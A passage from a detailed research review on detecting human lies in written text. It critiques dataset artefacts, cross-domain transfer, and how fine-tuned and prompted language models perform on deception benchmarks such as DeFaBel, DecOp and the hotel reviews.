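The last row contains no deliberate lies, yet the classifier distinguished the two groups with 85 to 88 percent accuracy. When the Prolific owners lied instead, accuracy was about a percentage point lower. So when the source already revealed the label, lying added nothing measurable. These figures are close to the accuracy of the n-gram classifiers on the original hotel reviews, where the truthful and fake reviews also came from different sites. The hotel classifiers could therefore have reached such accuracies without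 detecting lying, though this doesn't prove that they did.

The different source raised accuracy by 27 points for positive reviews and 15 for negative ones, while the lack of ownership raised it by only 6 and 4. (Soldner and colleagues report the combined effect of both confounds as an overestimation of 25 to 46 percent, but these are relative increases. In percentage points, the effect is 17 to 28.)

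Ownership is also less clearly a confound than source. Many people who post fake reviews have never used the product, so signs that a reviewer doesn't know the product may help identify fake reviews on a real site. Soldner and colleagues report that a 2016 study by Salvetti and colleagues found that a classifier had some success detecting invented reviews of unfamiliar products but none detecting lies about familiar ones.

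Even the comparison between honest and lying owners may include a confound. Honest complaints were about the phone the writer had liked least, and dishonest ones were about the phone they had liked most. People probably no longer use the phone they liked least. The honest complaints contained more words about the past and the dishonest ones more about the present, so the classifier may have partly distinguished old phones from current ones. Among positive reviews, the honest ones mentioned iPhones more often. So the 60 and 70 percent figures may still overstate how much lying itself contributed.

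Some of the Amazon reviews may also be fake, since sellers can get a "verified purchase" label on a fake review. Soldner and colleagues suggest that this could explain why adding lies on the Prolific side didn't raise accuracy. It doesn't affect the accuracies measured without Amazon data.

### Arguments people did not believe

Velutharambath and colleagues' DeFaBel datasets remove the difference in source and also separate lying from factual error. People wrote short arguments for factual claims, only some of which they believed. For example, someone who thinks that camels store water in their humps may argue that the humps store fat. The argument is factually correct but is labeled deceptive because the writer doesn't believe it.

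The researchers chose 50 questions about common misconceptions, turned them into yes-or-no questions and asked people how strongly they believed each claim. They kept the 30 claims on which beliefs varied most, so that people would argue both honestly and dishonestly.

In the first German version, participants had to write a convincing argument for a claim and then report whether they believed it. This produced 1,031 texts, 62 percent of them deceptive. But arguing for a claim can change someone's mind. A participant who talked herself into believing that watermelon seeds cause indigestion would report this new belief, and her text would be labeled "truthful".

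The later versions therefore established what each participant believed before the writing began. Participants saw five pairs of opposing claims, chose the claim they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for the claim and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers told them that convincing arguments would earn a bonus and that the texts would appear in a public forum. Everyone received the bonus. After removing unusable responses, the researchers had 968 German and 804 English texts, half of them deceptive.

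None of the dozens of cues tested from earlier research correlated significantly with deception in any of three datasets after a correction for the number of tests. The cues included pronouns, emotion words, sensory detail, text length and readability.

A non-significant result doesn't rule out a weak cue. With 804 texts and about 60 tests, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.12 to count as significant, which is about the strength of exclusive words in Hauch's meta-analysis. But the estimates for exclusive words were −0.02, −0.03 and 0.01, where positive values indicate truth, and all three 95 percent confidence intervals exclude 0.12. So even the best candidate for a general cue seems to be weaker here than in the meta-analysis, or absent.

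Text length may be an exception. People wrote slightly more when they argued against their beliefs, with a correlation of −0.09 in the English dataset and −0.08 in the later German one. Neither result is significant on its own, but a rough pooling of the two would pass the same correction. Even so, the effect would give an accuracy of only about 53 percent, and lies in Hauch's meta-analysis were shorter. Comparing each person's two texts would be a more sensitive test, because people differ a lot in how much they write.

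### The same methods on other essays

Velutharambath and colleagues then trained four classifiers on the cues and fine-tuned transformers on the texts. They did the same with earlier datasets, including the English opinions in DecOp and Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea's American and Indian essays. The test texts were always about topics that didn't occur in training. The table shows accuracies, with a range for the four cue-based classifiers.

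| Dataset | Training texts | Cues, cross-validation | Transformer, cross-validation | Cues, new topics | Transformer, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFaBel, English | 654 | 50–52% | 48% | 47–53% | 53% |
| DeFaBel, later German | 776 | 50–54% | 46% | 46–53% | 55% |
| DeFaBel, first German | 828 | 61–63% | 64% | 52–58% | 57% |
| American and Indian essays | 800 | 64–66% | 70% | 57–66% | 62% |
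| DecOp, English | 2,000 | 73–74% | 83% | 71–74% | 78% |

The accuracies of up to 64 percent on the first German version are no better than a constant guess. Always answering "deceptive" would get 64 percent in cross-validation and 57 percent on the new topics. On DecOp, by contrast, macro F1 was between 0.71 and 0.83. (Large language models that classified the DeFaBel texts from a prompt did poorly too.)

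The DeFaBel test sets for new topics have only 150 to 203 texts, so accuracy scores on them have margins of error of 7 or 8 percentage points. The cross-validation scores have margins of about 4 points, which makes a true accuracy of 60 percent unlikely but doesn't rule out 55 percent.

A shortage of training data doesn't by itself explain the difference between the datasets. The American and Indian essays supplied about as many training texts as DeFaBel, but the classifiers reached 64 to 70 percent on them in cross-validation. DecOp had more than twice as many, though, and training on only 650 of its texts would be an easy way to test how much of its lead remains.

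### Were the earlier successes artefacts?

Velutharambath and colleagues infer that classifiers succeeded on earlier datasets largely because of artefacts, patterns that come from how the texts were collected and not from deception. This is plausible for the hotel reviews, because the smartphone experiment shows how large such an effect can be. It's much less certain for the opinion essays, because the researchers didn't identify an artefact in DecOp, remove it and show that accuracy then fell.

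DecOp doesn't have the most obvious confound. Its truths and lies didn't come from different websites, since people wrote both kinds of text for the same study. Recognising which side of the cannabis debate a text supports is also of limited use when the test topic is new, unless opinions on the different topics go together. (They might, since someone who favours legal cannabis may also favour legal euthanasia.)

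The cues in DecOp are fairly strong. Use of "I" has a correlation of 0.30 with truth, enough for an accuracy of about 62 percent on its own, and text length has a correlation of 0.25. Both also correlate with truth in the American and Indian essays, which used a similar procedure, so the agreement could come from a shared artefact. But the same correlations appear, though weaker at 0.12 and 0.11, in a dataset of honest and invented plans for the coming week, where nobody argued against an opinion.

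These patterns are artefacts if they appear only when a researcher asks for a false opinion. But they may also occur outside the study, because people may have more to write about an opinion they really hold and more reason to bring themselves into it. If people who lie about their opinions to a friend or an employer also write less and use "I" less, the classifier has learned a real cue to that type of lie. Either way, the cue can fail on hotel reviews.

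The meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues gives the artefact explanation some support. In their regression, predicted accuracy varies by only about five points between types of model, but it is 62 percent for laboratory experiments, 80.5 percent for online experiments and 96.5 percent for data from mixed sources. The last figure rests on 31 models from six reports. How researchers collect their texts thus seems to matter more than which type of model they use. Loconte and colleagues point out that larger online datasets may account for part of this. And if classifiers learned only artefacts of single datasets, their average accuracy on different datasets should be lower than the 76 percent that the regression predicts.

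### Other explanations for the missing cues

DeFaBel's participants may not have been lying in the usual sense. They were paid to argue a side, so like debaters they had no need to feel guilty or fear being caught. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that persuasive language may hide any difference between liars and honest people. Someone asked to convince a reader that camels store fat has little reason to write "I think", whether or not they believe the claim. The DecOp participants also argued against their own opinions on request, but nobody asked them to be persuasive. The demand for persuasion may therefore have removed the cues more than the artificial lying did.

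The stakes were also low. The bonus was about half a euro, and few people care what strangers believe about camels. The DecOp participants had no more to lose materially, but they wrote about abortion and gay marriage, which many people feel strongly about. If lies are detectable because liars feel guilt or fear, as some theories hold, lies about camels should contain weaker cues.

Chatbot use could also contribute to the difference between DeFaBel and DecOp. The researchers collected the DeFaBel texts between October 2023 and early 2025, and some responses seemed to come from text generators. They screened for these by writing time and formatting but acknowledge that they may have missed some. A participant who had a chatbot write both arguments would leave few traces of their own beliefs in either. DecOp dates from 2020, before such tools were in common use.

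Finally, DeFaBel tests only one type of lie, which is arguing for a claim one doesn't believe. Even if people can do this convincingly without producing cues to deception, a suspect who invents an alibi may still produce them. An alibi requires remembered or invented events, while an argument about camels requires only reasons, which believers and sceptics can find in the same places. DeFaBel is therefore good evidence against strong cues that accompany every lie, but it provides little evidence about cues specific to alibis or fake reviews. Researchers could test whether persuasion hides the cues by asking some people to state an opinion and others to convince a reader of it, while keeping the topics and the participants' beliefs the same.

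## Do large language models detect human lies any better?

On the datasets researchers have tried, large language models are sometimes a few points more accurate than older classifiers, but they have the same trouble with new types of lie. A large language model might recognise lies that a classifier trained on a few thousand hotel reviews would miss, because it picks up a great deal about language and the world as it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text.

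Researchers either fine-tune a large language model on labelled truths and lies, as others did with BERT and RoBERTa, or leave it unchanged and prompt it by describing the task and asking for a label. A zero-shot prompt contains no labelled examples, while a few-shot prompt contains a handful. These examples usually come from the same dataset as the text to be judged, so few-shot accuracy is a kind of in-domain accuracy. Only zero-shot prompting avoids exposing the model to the dataset's quirks before it judges the text.

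### Fine-tuning on opinions, memories and plans

In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a free Google model that answers every task in words, so it writes out the label. They believed they were the first to try a large language model on lie detection. The model was large only by the standards of the time. The bigger version they used, called "base", has about 250 million adjustable parameters, while the chatbots that other researchers later prompted have billions.

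They used three English datasets:

- 2,500 honest and false opinions from DecOp, on abortion, cannabis and three other topics
- 5,506 stories about a memorable event, either remembered or invented
- 1,640 honest and invented plans for the coming week

The stories average 255 words and the other texts between 50 and 60. Liars and truth-tellers wrote about the same topics. In the opinion dataset, where each person wrote five texts, nobody's texts appeared in both training and test. (The stories come from a study of memory and imagination, so calling the invented ones lies is a stretch.)

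Loconte and Russo's team trained the model in three ways: on one dataset at a time, on two datasets with the third as the test, and on all three combined. The table shows the accuracy of the model's base version and of a logistic regression on word counts.

| Test texts | Word counts, same dataset | FLAN-T5, same dataset | FLAN-T5, the other two datasets | FLAN-T5, all three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
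| Opinions | 76.2% | 82.6% | 49.4% | 82.7% |
| Memories | 57.6% | 80.6% | 54.2% | 79.9% |
| Plans | 67.1% | 71.5% | 55.7% | 72.3% |

Fine-tuning helped within a dataset. On the long stories, the fine-tuned model beat the word counts by 23 points, a bigger gain than most changes of model have brought in this field. But nearly all of its advantage over guessing disappeared when it had seen no examples from the test dataset.

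Accuracy did not fall to chance on every dataset. The 54.2 percent on stories is above chance, since the margin of error with 5,506 stories is only 1.3 points. The 55.7 percent on plans also beats the 52.3 percent that always answering "deceptive" would score. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over, but too little to be useful.

When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the smaller version of FLAN-T5 was up to four percentage points less accurate than the base version. On unseen datasets it was slightly more accurate, averaging 54.6 percent compared with 53.1 percent for the base version. Panda and Levitan had found much the same with BERT.

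The three datasets also contain conflicting cues, which helps explain the failure. True opinions and memories were longer than false ones, but true plans were shorter, at 47 words compared with 54. People used "I" and "we" more in honest opinions, but more in dishonest memories and plans. Concrete words were a sign of truth in memories and the strongest sign of truth in plans, but the strongest sign of lying in opinions. A model trained on memories and plans would therefore learn two rules that are backwards for opinions, and this transfer had the lowest accuracy.

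### Why the mixed test isn't a test of transfer

When Loconte and colleagues mixed all three datasets, the base version was right 79.3 percent of the time. They take this as evidence that large language models can generalise across contexts, unlike earlier classifiers.

The mixed test is weaker evidence than that, because its training data contained nine tenths of the opinions, memories and plans. For every test text, the model had already trained on well over a thousand texts from the same dataset. It could have learned a separate rule for each kind of text and picked the rule by recognising the kind, which is easy when one text gives an opinion on abortion and another describes a plan to take a child swimming on Saturday.

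The accuracies fit this explanation. When the model was trained on all three datasets together, its accuracy on each was within a point of what it reached when trained on that dataset alone. If it had found a general rule for lying, examples of false opinions should have helped it with false plans, and accuracy on each dataset should have risen. The 79.3 percent is the average of the three accuracies, weighted by the number of texts. The mixed test does show that one model can hold several rules at once without getting much worse at any of them, though the smaller version lost one or two points on each. This helps someone who knows in advance which types of lie will turn up and has labelled examples of all of them.

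The researchers then compared the truths and lies that the mixed model had labelled correctly. The truths differed from the lies mainly in length, complexity and analytical style, cues that theories of mental effort predict. Among the texts the model got wrong, truths and lies showed almost no such differences. Loconte and colleagues ask whether these cues might be more general than others. But the stories make up 57 percent of the mixed data and may account for much of the pattern, and in the plans the difference in length is reversed.

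### Trial clips, interviews and reviews

Miah and colleagues used both methods on the same texts, so the results can be compared directly. They prompted and fine-tuned two free models, Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (nine billion), and prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o. The texts were the 121 transcripts of trial clips, 320 transcripts of people describing someone they liked or disliked, and the 1,600 hotel reviews.

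| Model | Use | Trial clips | Interviews | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | No examples | 54.7% | 49.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 2 | No examples | 67.8% | 52.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | No examples | 67.6% | 52.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | Best few-shot prompt | 71.7% | 57.0% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 2 | Best few-shot prompt | 71.7% | 55.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | Best few-shot prompt | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
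| Llama 3.1 | Fine-tuned | 69.6% | 57.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 2 | Fine-tuned | 75.2% | 66.6% | 90.3% |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 76.3% | 67.9% | 88.1% |

Without examples, the models were close to guessing on the interviews and, apart from GPT-4o, on the reviews. Simple word counts reach almost 90 percent accuracy on the same reviews. A general model is trained on far more reviews than any student has read, yet it does about as well on this dataset as Ott's three students did. The differences between the truthful reviews and the fake ones therefore don't look like signs of lying, even to a well-read judge.

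Fine-tuned on the reviews, Llama 3.1 reached 92.3 percent, the best result in the table and about two and a half points above what Ott and colleagues got from a support vector machine in 2011 on the positive half of the same dataset. On the clips and the interviews, RoBERTa beat both fine-tuned models with less than a fiftieth of the parameters. None of these tests used one dataset for training and another for testing, so the 92.3 percent doesn't measure transfer.

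Few-shot prompting fell in between. Miah and colleagues put up to ten labelled examples in a prompt, chosen either at random or by their similarity to the text in question. About seven of the ten reviews most similar to a fake review were also fake, compared with about five expected in a balanced dataset if fakes did not resemble each other. The examples may therefore have helped simply because the model could copy the majority label. The fakes probably resemble each other because Mechanical Turk workers wrote them all to the same instructions. If so, the examples gave the model access to the same confound that the older classifiers use.

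On the trial clips, choosing similar examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.7 to 79.6 percent, a difference of nine or ten clips. The similar examples weren't more likely to have the right label overall. But unless the researchers kept each speaker's clips together, the most similar transcript may well be from the same speaker, and one such example could be enough to reveal the right label.

### Shifting the bias without detecting more lies

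The most thorough prompting experiments use DeFaBel, a dataset of arguments people wrote for claims they did or didn't believe. Velutharambath and colleagues started with a simple prompt that asked whether the author was being deceptive. It defined deception as intentionally stating something the author knows to be untrue or misrepresenting their own thoughts, and added that intention matters more than factual accuracy because the author may hold false beliefs. They tested the prompt with Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen-14B and GPT-4o-mini on DeFaBel and four older English datasets.

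All four models showed truth bias, recognising most truths but missing most lies. The bias was especially strong on DeFaBel. On most datasets the models did worse than fine-tuned transformers or classifiers trained on cues, but that comparison favours the trained classifiers because they were trained on labelled texts from the same dataset.

Next the researchers tried eight more elaborate prompts on three of the models. In one, they told the model to look for contradictions, strategic framing, emotional consistency and plausibility. In three others, they added two truthful and two deceptive examples, chosen at random in one prompt, by similar style in another and by similar meaning in the third. The remaining four were the same prompts with an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

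With step-by-step reasoning, the bias reversed. The models labeled more texts deceptive, Mistral most of all, so they detected more lies but also mislabeled more honest texts as lies.

A reversal like this can raise a model's score without making it any better at detecting lies. On a balanced dataset, a model that can't tell lies from truths and answers "truthful" 90 percent of the time catches 10 percent of lies, recognises 90 percent of truths, and has an F1 of 0.17 on the deceptive label. If a new prompt makes it answer "deceptive" 70 percent of the time, its F1 rises to 0.58 while its accuracy stays at 50 percent. Clay and colleagues saw the same kind of shift, in the other direction, when they gave Gemini more context on the game Avalon.

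On DeFaBel, the best F1 scores from these prompts were mostly between 0.53 and 0.57. One prompt reached 0.73, but only because the model labeled every text deceptive. Even 0.57 is probably too high, since it is the best of several scores on a small test set.

The models did better on the older datasets. With four examples of similar meaning in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.75 on the DecOp opinions and on the single sentences that people wrote about any topic. The opinion scores are close to those of fine-tuned transformers, and Velutharambath and colleagues again suspect that regularities in the dataset explain them. The models may have done well on the single sentences because many are claims about the world, and a model can catch some lies by checking them against facts it learned in training. This gives it an advantage over classifiers that count pronouns, but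 only when the lie is also a factual error.

Larger models hardly improved overall scores. Velutharambath and colleagues gave six of the prompts to GPT-4o and to a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Both models showed the truth bias with every prompt, even the step-by-step instruction, which had made smaller models lean towards judging statements deceptive.

Velutharambath and colleagues think language models judge too many texts truthful because developers train them to be helpful and because they treat plausible text as honest. The bias may also be a reasonable response to missing information. Most of what people write is sincere, and the simple prompt doesn't state that half the texts are lies, so a model should lean towards "truthful". Including the share of lies in the prompt would be an easy way to test how much of the bias this explains, though it would again shift the answers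 without necessarily making the model better at telling lies from truths.

Not all language models lean toward judging statements true. Miah and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 tended to call trial clips deceptive when the prompt included notes on gestures. On the interviews, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 52 percent and an F1 of 0.44 when given no examples. If that F1 is an average over both labels, the model must have given almost nine in ten interviews the same label.

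### The reasons the models gave

With the simple prompt, the models also had to give a short reason and a longer explanation. To study the errors, Velutharambath and colleagues used embeddings to group similar short reasons from Mistral, the most accurate of the four models. They then named the groups by hand.

When Mistral missed a lie, its explanations often cited an honest tone, emotion or a coherent account. On the opinion datasets, it treated statements of personal belief as a sign of sincerity, although people faking an opinion make such statements too. On DeFaBel and the single sentences, its explanations for missed lies often cited factual accuracy. When it labeled an honest text as a lie, the most common reason given was that the text misrepresented facts or science, even though its instructions were that intention matters more than factual accuracy.

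The camel texts show how uninformative a model's reasons for its labels can be. Velutharambath and colleagues print four arguments, two claiming that the humps store fat and two that they store water. In each pair, one author believed the claim and the other didn't. Mistral labelled all four truthful, and its explanations described both the fat claim and the water claim as accurate. It accepted whatever the text asserted, without checking the facts consistently.

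Miah and colleagues found that the models gave reasons like those in a textbook on lie detection. They treated specific detail and strong emotion as signs of truth, and vagueness, hesitation and justification as signs of lying. In a sample of 86 hotel reviews where Llama 3.1's reasons mentioned detail, it called all 67 that lacked detail fake, but 13 were genuine. It called the other 19 genuine, but seven were fake. In the interviews, people were often vague when they talked about a friend they disliked, and 11 of the 16 people Llama called deceptive for being vague were telling the truth.

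Psychologists have proposed most of these cues, and Hauch's meta-analysis found them to be weak or dependent on the setting. The models were presumably trained on a lot of text about how liars are supposed to behave. If so, a prompted model may apply the same rather inaccurate theory of lying to every domain.

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its label. With the simple prompt, the label came first and the reasons after it. A language model writes one word at a time, so reasons that come after the label can't have influenced it. Some explanations also don't match the text. For one deceptive trial clip, a model justified the label "truthful" by the absence of any hesitation, although the transcript contains "um" twice.

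Asking for the reasoning first doesn't seem to solve this. In Miah and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.1's accuracy on the trial clips was 65.7 percent when the label came first and 58.1 percent when the reasoning came first. For Gemma 2, the figures were 68.2 and 58.7 percent. Only Gemma 2 on the hotel reviews did better with reasoning first, by two points. Miah and colleagues also note that reasoning written before the label tends to weigh cues on both sides, which makes it harder to tell what determined the label.

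### Had the models already read the test?

Many deception datasets are public, and developers train language models on much of the public internet. A model trained on a test text together with its label could recall the label, which would look like lie detection. The hotel reviews have been free to use for over a decade. The memories and plans that Loconte and colleagues used are available for download, though they had to request access to the opinions, which come from the DecOp dataset. The developers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 haven't published their full training data, so outsiders can't check directly whether it includes these texts.

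GPT-4o's zero-shot score of 58.5 percent suggests that it hadn't memorised the labels of the hotel reviews, or couldn't recall them when asked. Fine-tuning could still exploit familiarity with the reviews themselves. The genuine reviews were on travel sites before they were in any dataset, so a model may have been trained on them more often than on the fakes, which would make them more predictable to it. But classifiers that use word counts, with no earlier training, get almost 90 percent on this dataset, so familiarity isn't needed to explain most of Llama 3.1's 92 percent.

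Prior knowledge is harder to rule out for the trial clips, because a model may recognise a case even if it has never seen the dataset. Many of the labels follow the verdict, so a transcript that names a victim or describes a well-known crime may give the label away to a model trained on text that reports who was convicted. When given no examples, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 did much better on the clips than on the interviews. They may have recognised some of the cases, or they may associate denials with guilt, which would help because the guilty defendants in the dataset deny a lot. Replacing the names and places in the transcripts would help to separate these explanations.

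DeFaBel is much less open to this problem, because the researchers collected its later German and English texts between September 2024 and February 2025, after Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini had come out. The prompted models did well on DecOp and badly on DeFaBel, and classifiers trained only on cues, which can't have seen either dataset in advance, show the same gap. Contamination may therefore have raised the prompted models' scores on DecOp, but the gap would exist without it.

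Language models have probably seen DeFaBel's topics in training, because the topics come from TruthfulQA, a public set of questions about common misconceptions that developers have used to test language models. A model can learn from the questions and answers what camels store in their humps, but not what the writer of a given text believes. Training on the answers may even make the model less accurate, by leading it to judge whether the text is true instead of whether the writer believes it.

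### The average result, and newer models

The 2026 meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues also compares types of model. Its regression predicts 78.7 percent accuracy for large language models, 79.9 percent for simple statistical models such as logistic regression, and 83.4 percent for transformers such as BERT. (These are predictions for the average mix of datasets and methods in the literature, which is why they are so much higher than the zero-shot scores above.)

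The meta-analysis doesn't show that large language models are inherently worse, because researchers mostly prompted them but trained the other models on labelled lies. The 511 large language models also come from only 12 reports, so a few researchers' choices of prompt and dataset could account for the 1.2-point gap. Comparing fine-tuned models is fairer. In Miah and colleagues' experiment, which did this, the larger models outperformed RoBERTa on reviews but did worse on the other two datasets.

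The literature searches for the meta-analysis ended in March 2025, and every model described here came out before then, so the evidence concerns models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, which is a reason not to expect much from size, but this finding compares models of the same generation. It also doesn't cover models trained specifically to reason at length, since Velutharambath and colleagues only asked ordinary chat models to think step by step.

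A better model could help more with some lies than with others. A suspect's alibi may conflict with a train timetable or with something he said an hour earlier, and a model that notices more of these conflicts will catch more liars. But if a sincere believer could have written the same argument as a liar, a better model may find no more evidence of lying in it than a weaker one.

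## Which changes to training improve transfer?

Researchers have tried to improve transfer by choosing training data more similar to the target data, using features that depend less on the topic, changing the model's structure and pooling many datasets. The largest gains came from adding labelled texts from the target dataset. This isn't possible for a type of lie that nobody has labelled yet, and on such lies most methods have scored within a few points of random guessing.

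### Choosing the nearest source

Someone with unlabelled texts could look for the most similar labelled dataset and train on that. Panda and Levitan tried five ways to measure the distance between their datasets of hotel reviews, news articles, single sentences, essays and politicians' statements:

- **Vocabulary:** 1 minus the number of words the two datasets share, divided by the number that occur in either.
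- **Word frequency:** 1 − e^(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frequencies of each dataset's 1,000 most common words.
- **Word weights:** the average difference, ignoring sign, between the weights that logistic regressions give the same word in the two datasets. This requires labels from the target.
- **Text embeddings:** (1 − cos θ) / 2, where θ is the angle between the two datasets' average embeddings.
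- **Word similarities:** a comparison of how similar the common words of one dataset are to those of the other, using embeddings trained on each.

Panda and Levitan tested whether greater distance went with lower accuracy across the twenty transfers of their fine-tuned BERT. They computed the text embeddings in four ways and calculated eight correlations in all. The strongest was −0.52, for embeddings from DistilBERT before any fine-tuning, but it would not be significant after correcting for eight tests. The others ranged from −0.36 to +0.10 and weren't significant even before correction.

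Panda and Levitan then used the distances to recommend a source for each target. They report an average accuracy of 55.0 percent with the best distance measure, compared with 51.1 percent for a source picked at random. But their results table seems to swap source and target. It lists 62.0 percent with news as the target, but that is the accuracy of the classifier trained on news and tested on politicians' statements. Three of the five accuracies averaged to get 55.0 percent come from tests on politicians' statements, where always answering "deceptive" gets 64.8 percent.

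The embedding distance is the same in both directions, so the twenty transfers are enough to work out the correct scores. The recommended sources average 49 or 52 percent, depending on which of two datasets is nearest to the politicians' statements. That is no better than picking at random. Even choosing the best source for every target would have averaged only 56.5 percent, compared with 53.0 percent for the best constant guess.

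These five datasets may be too different for any choice to help. Papantoniou and colleagues, who had some more similar datasets, fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on one dataset at a time and tested it on others, including the 600 American essays. A model trained on 600 Indian essays about the same topics classified 68.0 percent of the American essays correctly. Accuracy was 60.3 percent after training on 346 Mexican essays, in Spanish, and 51.0 percent after training on 3,685 English texts of other kinds, mostly reviews.

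A small dataset with the same type of lie, even in another language, was far more useful than a dataset six times as large with other types. All three groups of essay writers had followed nearly the same instructions, so part of this success may come from shared artefacts. This approach needs no labels from the target itself, but it does need labelled lies of the same type.

### Adding labelled texts from the target

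Panda and Levitan also added a third, two thirds or all of the target's training texts to the source's. The table gives average accuracy over the twenty pairs, and the last row is for training on the target alone.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| Source and a third of the target | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| Source and two thirds of the target | 63.3% | 66.9% |
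| Source and all of the target | 63.3% | 70.3% |
| Target only | 66.8% | 72.5% |

Adding a third of the target dataset's texts to the training data raised BERT's accuracy by 14 points. Panda and Levitan call this "few-shot" training, though a third is about 100 essays or 3,400 politicians' statements, depending on the dataset.

The source data seems to have contributed little or nothing. BERT was two points more accurate when trained on the target's texts alone than on the same texts plus a source, and adding a source raised its accuracy in only four of the twenty pairs. The experiment didn't include a model trained on just a third of the target's texts, so it's impossible to tell whether the source helps when target labels are scarce, which is when help would matter most.

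Training BERT on all five datasets at once made it less accurate on each. Its accuracy fell from 90.9 to 72.2 percent on hotel reviews and from 61.3 to 48.7 percent on essays. Panda and Levitan suspect that the datasets contain conflicting cues. When they plotted the embeddings of a BERT fine-tuned on hotel reviews, the reviews split into two clusters, each with about 80 percent of one label, but texts from the other datasets did not. After fine-tuning on several datasets, each dataset split separately. BERT appears to learn a different rule for each dataset rather than a common rule for deception. However, FLAN-T5 kept its accuracy when Loconte, Russo and colleagues trained it on three datasets together.

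### Features that depend less on the topic

According to reality monitoring theory, liars should give fewer details whatever the topic, and they may also avoid claims that others can check. In *Using linguistically-defined specific details to detect deception across domains*, Vogler and Pearl tried to count such details by their grammatical form. Their seven features cover number words, proper nouns, adjective phrases, prepositional phrases that describe something, and strings of nouns such as "airport shuttle".

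Support vector machines were trained on hotel reviews, Mihalcea and Strapparava's essays, and 720 answers to interview questions. Interviewees switched between telling the truth and lying after every three questions. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which random guessing would average 50 percent.

| Training data | Test data | N-grams | N-grams and details | Details alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
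| Positive hotel reviews | Negative hotel reviews | 74.5% | 74.5% | 60.5% |
| Negative hotel reviews | Positive hotel reviews | 79.0% | 79.5% | 61.0% |
| Essays on two topics | Essays on the third (average) | 62.7% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Hotel reviews and essays | Interviews | 53.5% | 54.5% | 51.5% |
| Essays and interviews | Hotel reviews | 51.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| Hotel reviews and interviews | Essays | 51.5% | 52.0% | 54.5% |

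Vogler and Pearl conclude that details are most useful when the training and test texts differ greatly in content, and mainly for catching lies. When they trained on hotel reviews and interviews and tested on essays, the share of lies caught rose from 19 percent with n-grams to 82 percent with details alone. But the share of truths correctly identified fell from 84 to 27 percent, so most of the change came from the classifier labelling more texts deceptive. Its F1 on lies was 0.64, below the 0.67 it would get by labelling every text deceptive.

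That leaves a gain of about three points in two of the three hardest transfers and a loss of two points in the other. Number words may be worth testing further. They were among the most heavily weighted features in all three of these transfers when the classifier could also use n-grams, and they were more common in truths across the three datasets combined. That difference wasn't significant in the interviews alone.

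Another way to reduce a classifier's dependence on the topic is to mask domain-specific terms before training. *Exploring Deceptive Domain Transfer Strategies* (Shahriar, Mukherjee and Gnawali, 2023) describes such a method by Sánchez-Junquera and colleagues (2020). With masking, "the bathroom at the Hilton was small" might become "the * at the * was small". The classifier can then no longer use the hotel's name, but it also loses "bathroom", which may be a real sign that the writer stayed there. It can also still use differences in style between, say, Mechanical Turk workers and TripAdvisor users.

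Panda and Levitan went further than partial masking and replaced every word with its part of speech. Average accuracy on other datasets rose only from 50.2 to 51.1 percent, while accuracy on the training dataset fell from 66.8 to 60.3 percent. The gap narrowed mostly because the classifier got worse on the training dataset, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show that a remedy works. This result doesn't rule out partial masking, which keeps more information.

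### Shared and separate layers

If each domain needs its own rule, a model could share what the domains have in common and keep the rest apart. Shahriar and colleagues built such a model for news, tweets and reviews. All texts pass through the same BERT, and each domain then has its own final layers. This is called multi-task training. Training minimises

total loss = loss on the target + λ × loss on the helper domain

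where λ sets how much the helper domain counts. Errors on either domain change the shared BERT, but each domain's final layers learn only from its own texts.

The next table compares F1 on the deceptive label for a BERT trained on only the target domain, a single BERT trained on all three domains without separate layers, and the multi-task model.

| Test texts | Always "deceptive" | Target alone | All three, no separate layers | Multi-task |
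|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Tweets | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Reviews | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The largest gain over training on the target alone was on reviews, where F1 rose 5.28 points, from 31.76 to 37.04. The gain is sizeable relative to the constant guess, and it suggests that data from another domain can help a model that also has plenty of labelled target texts.

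The labels make it hard to tell what the model shares between domains. The review labels come from Yelp's filter, the news labels come from PolitiFact and from ratings of whole news sites, and the tweets are labelled as rumours or non-rumours. People can spread a rumour that they believe. The shared layers may therefore have learned something useful about unreliable text without learning anything about deception.

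The gain also disappears without labelled texts from the target domain. When the listed training domains were only the other two, F1 was 0.77 on news, 0.67 on tweets and 0.22 on reviews, about what a classifier would score by always answering "deceptive". The design makes this likely, because a new domain has no final layers of its own until someone labels examples to train them.

### Training on every dataset but one

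A classifier trained on many kinds of lies might learn what they have in common. Papantoniou and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on five American datasets, training on four and testing on the fifth. They tried seven kinds of input, including linguistic cues and n-grams of words, letters and speech sounds.

| Dataset left out | Linguistic cues | Best of seven inputs | Best constant guess |
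|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago hotel reviews | 52% | 62% | 50% |
| Amazon book reviews | 58% | 59% | 50% |
| Boulder reviews | 58% | 67% | 70% |
| American essays | 51% | 57% | 50% |
| Bluff radio stories | 33% | 67% | 67% |

The larger and more varied training data did not clearly help. The best result relative to guessing was on the Chicago hotel reviews, probably because the Boulder reviews in the training data include hotels. Choosing the best of seven results also makes the method look better than it is.

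(Papantoniou and colleagues count 480 truthful and 1,102 deceptive reviews in the Boulder corpus, which supports the view that most of them are deceptive.)

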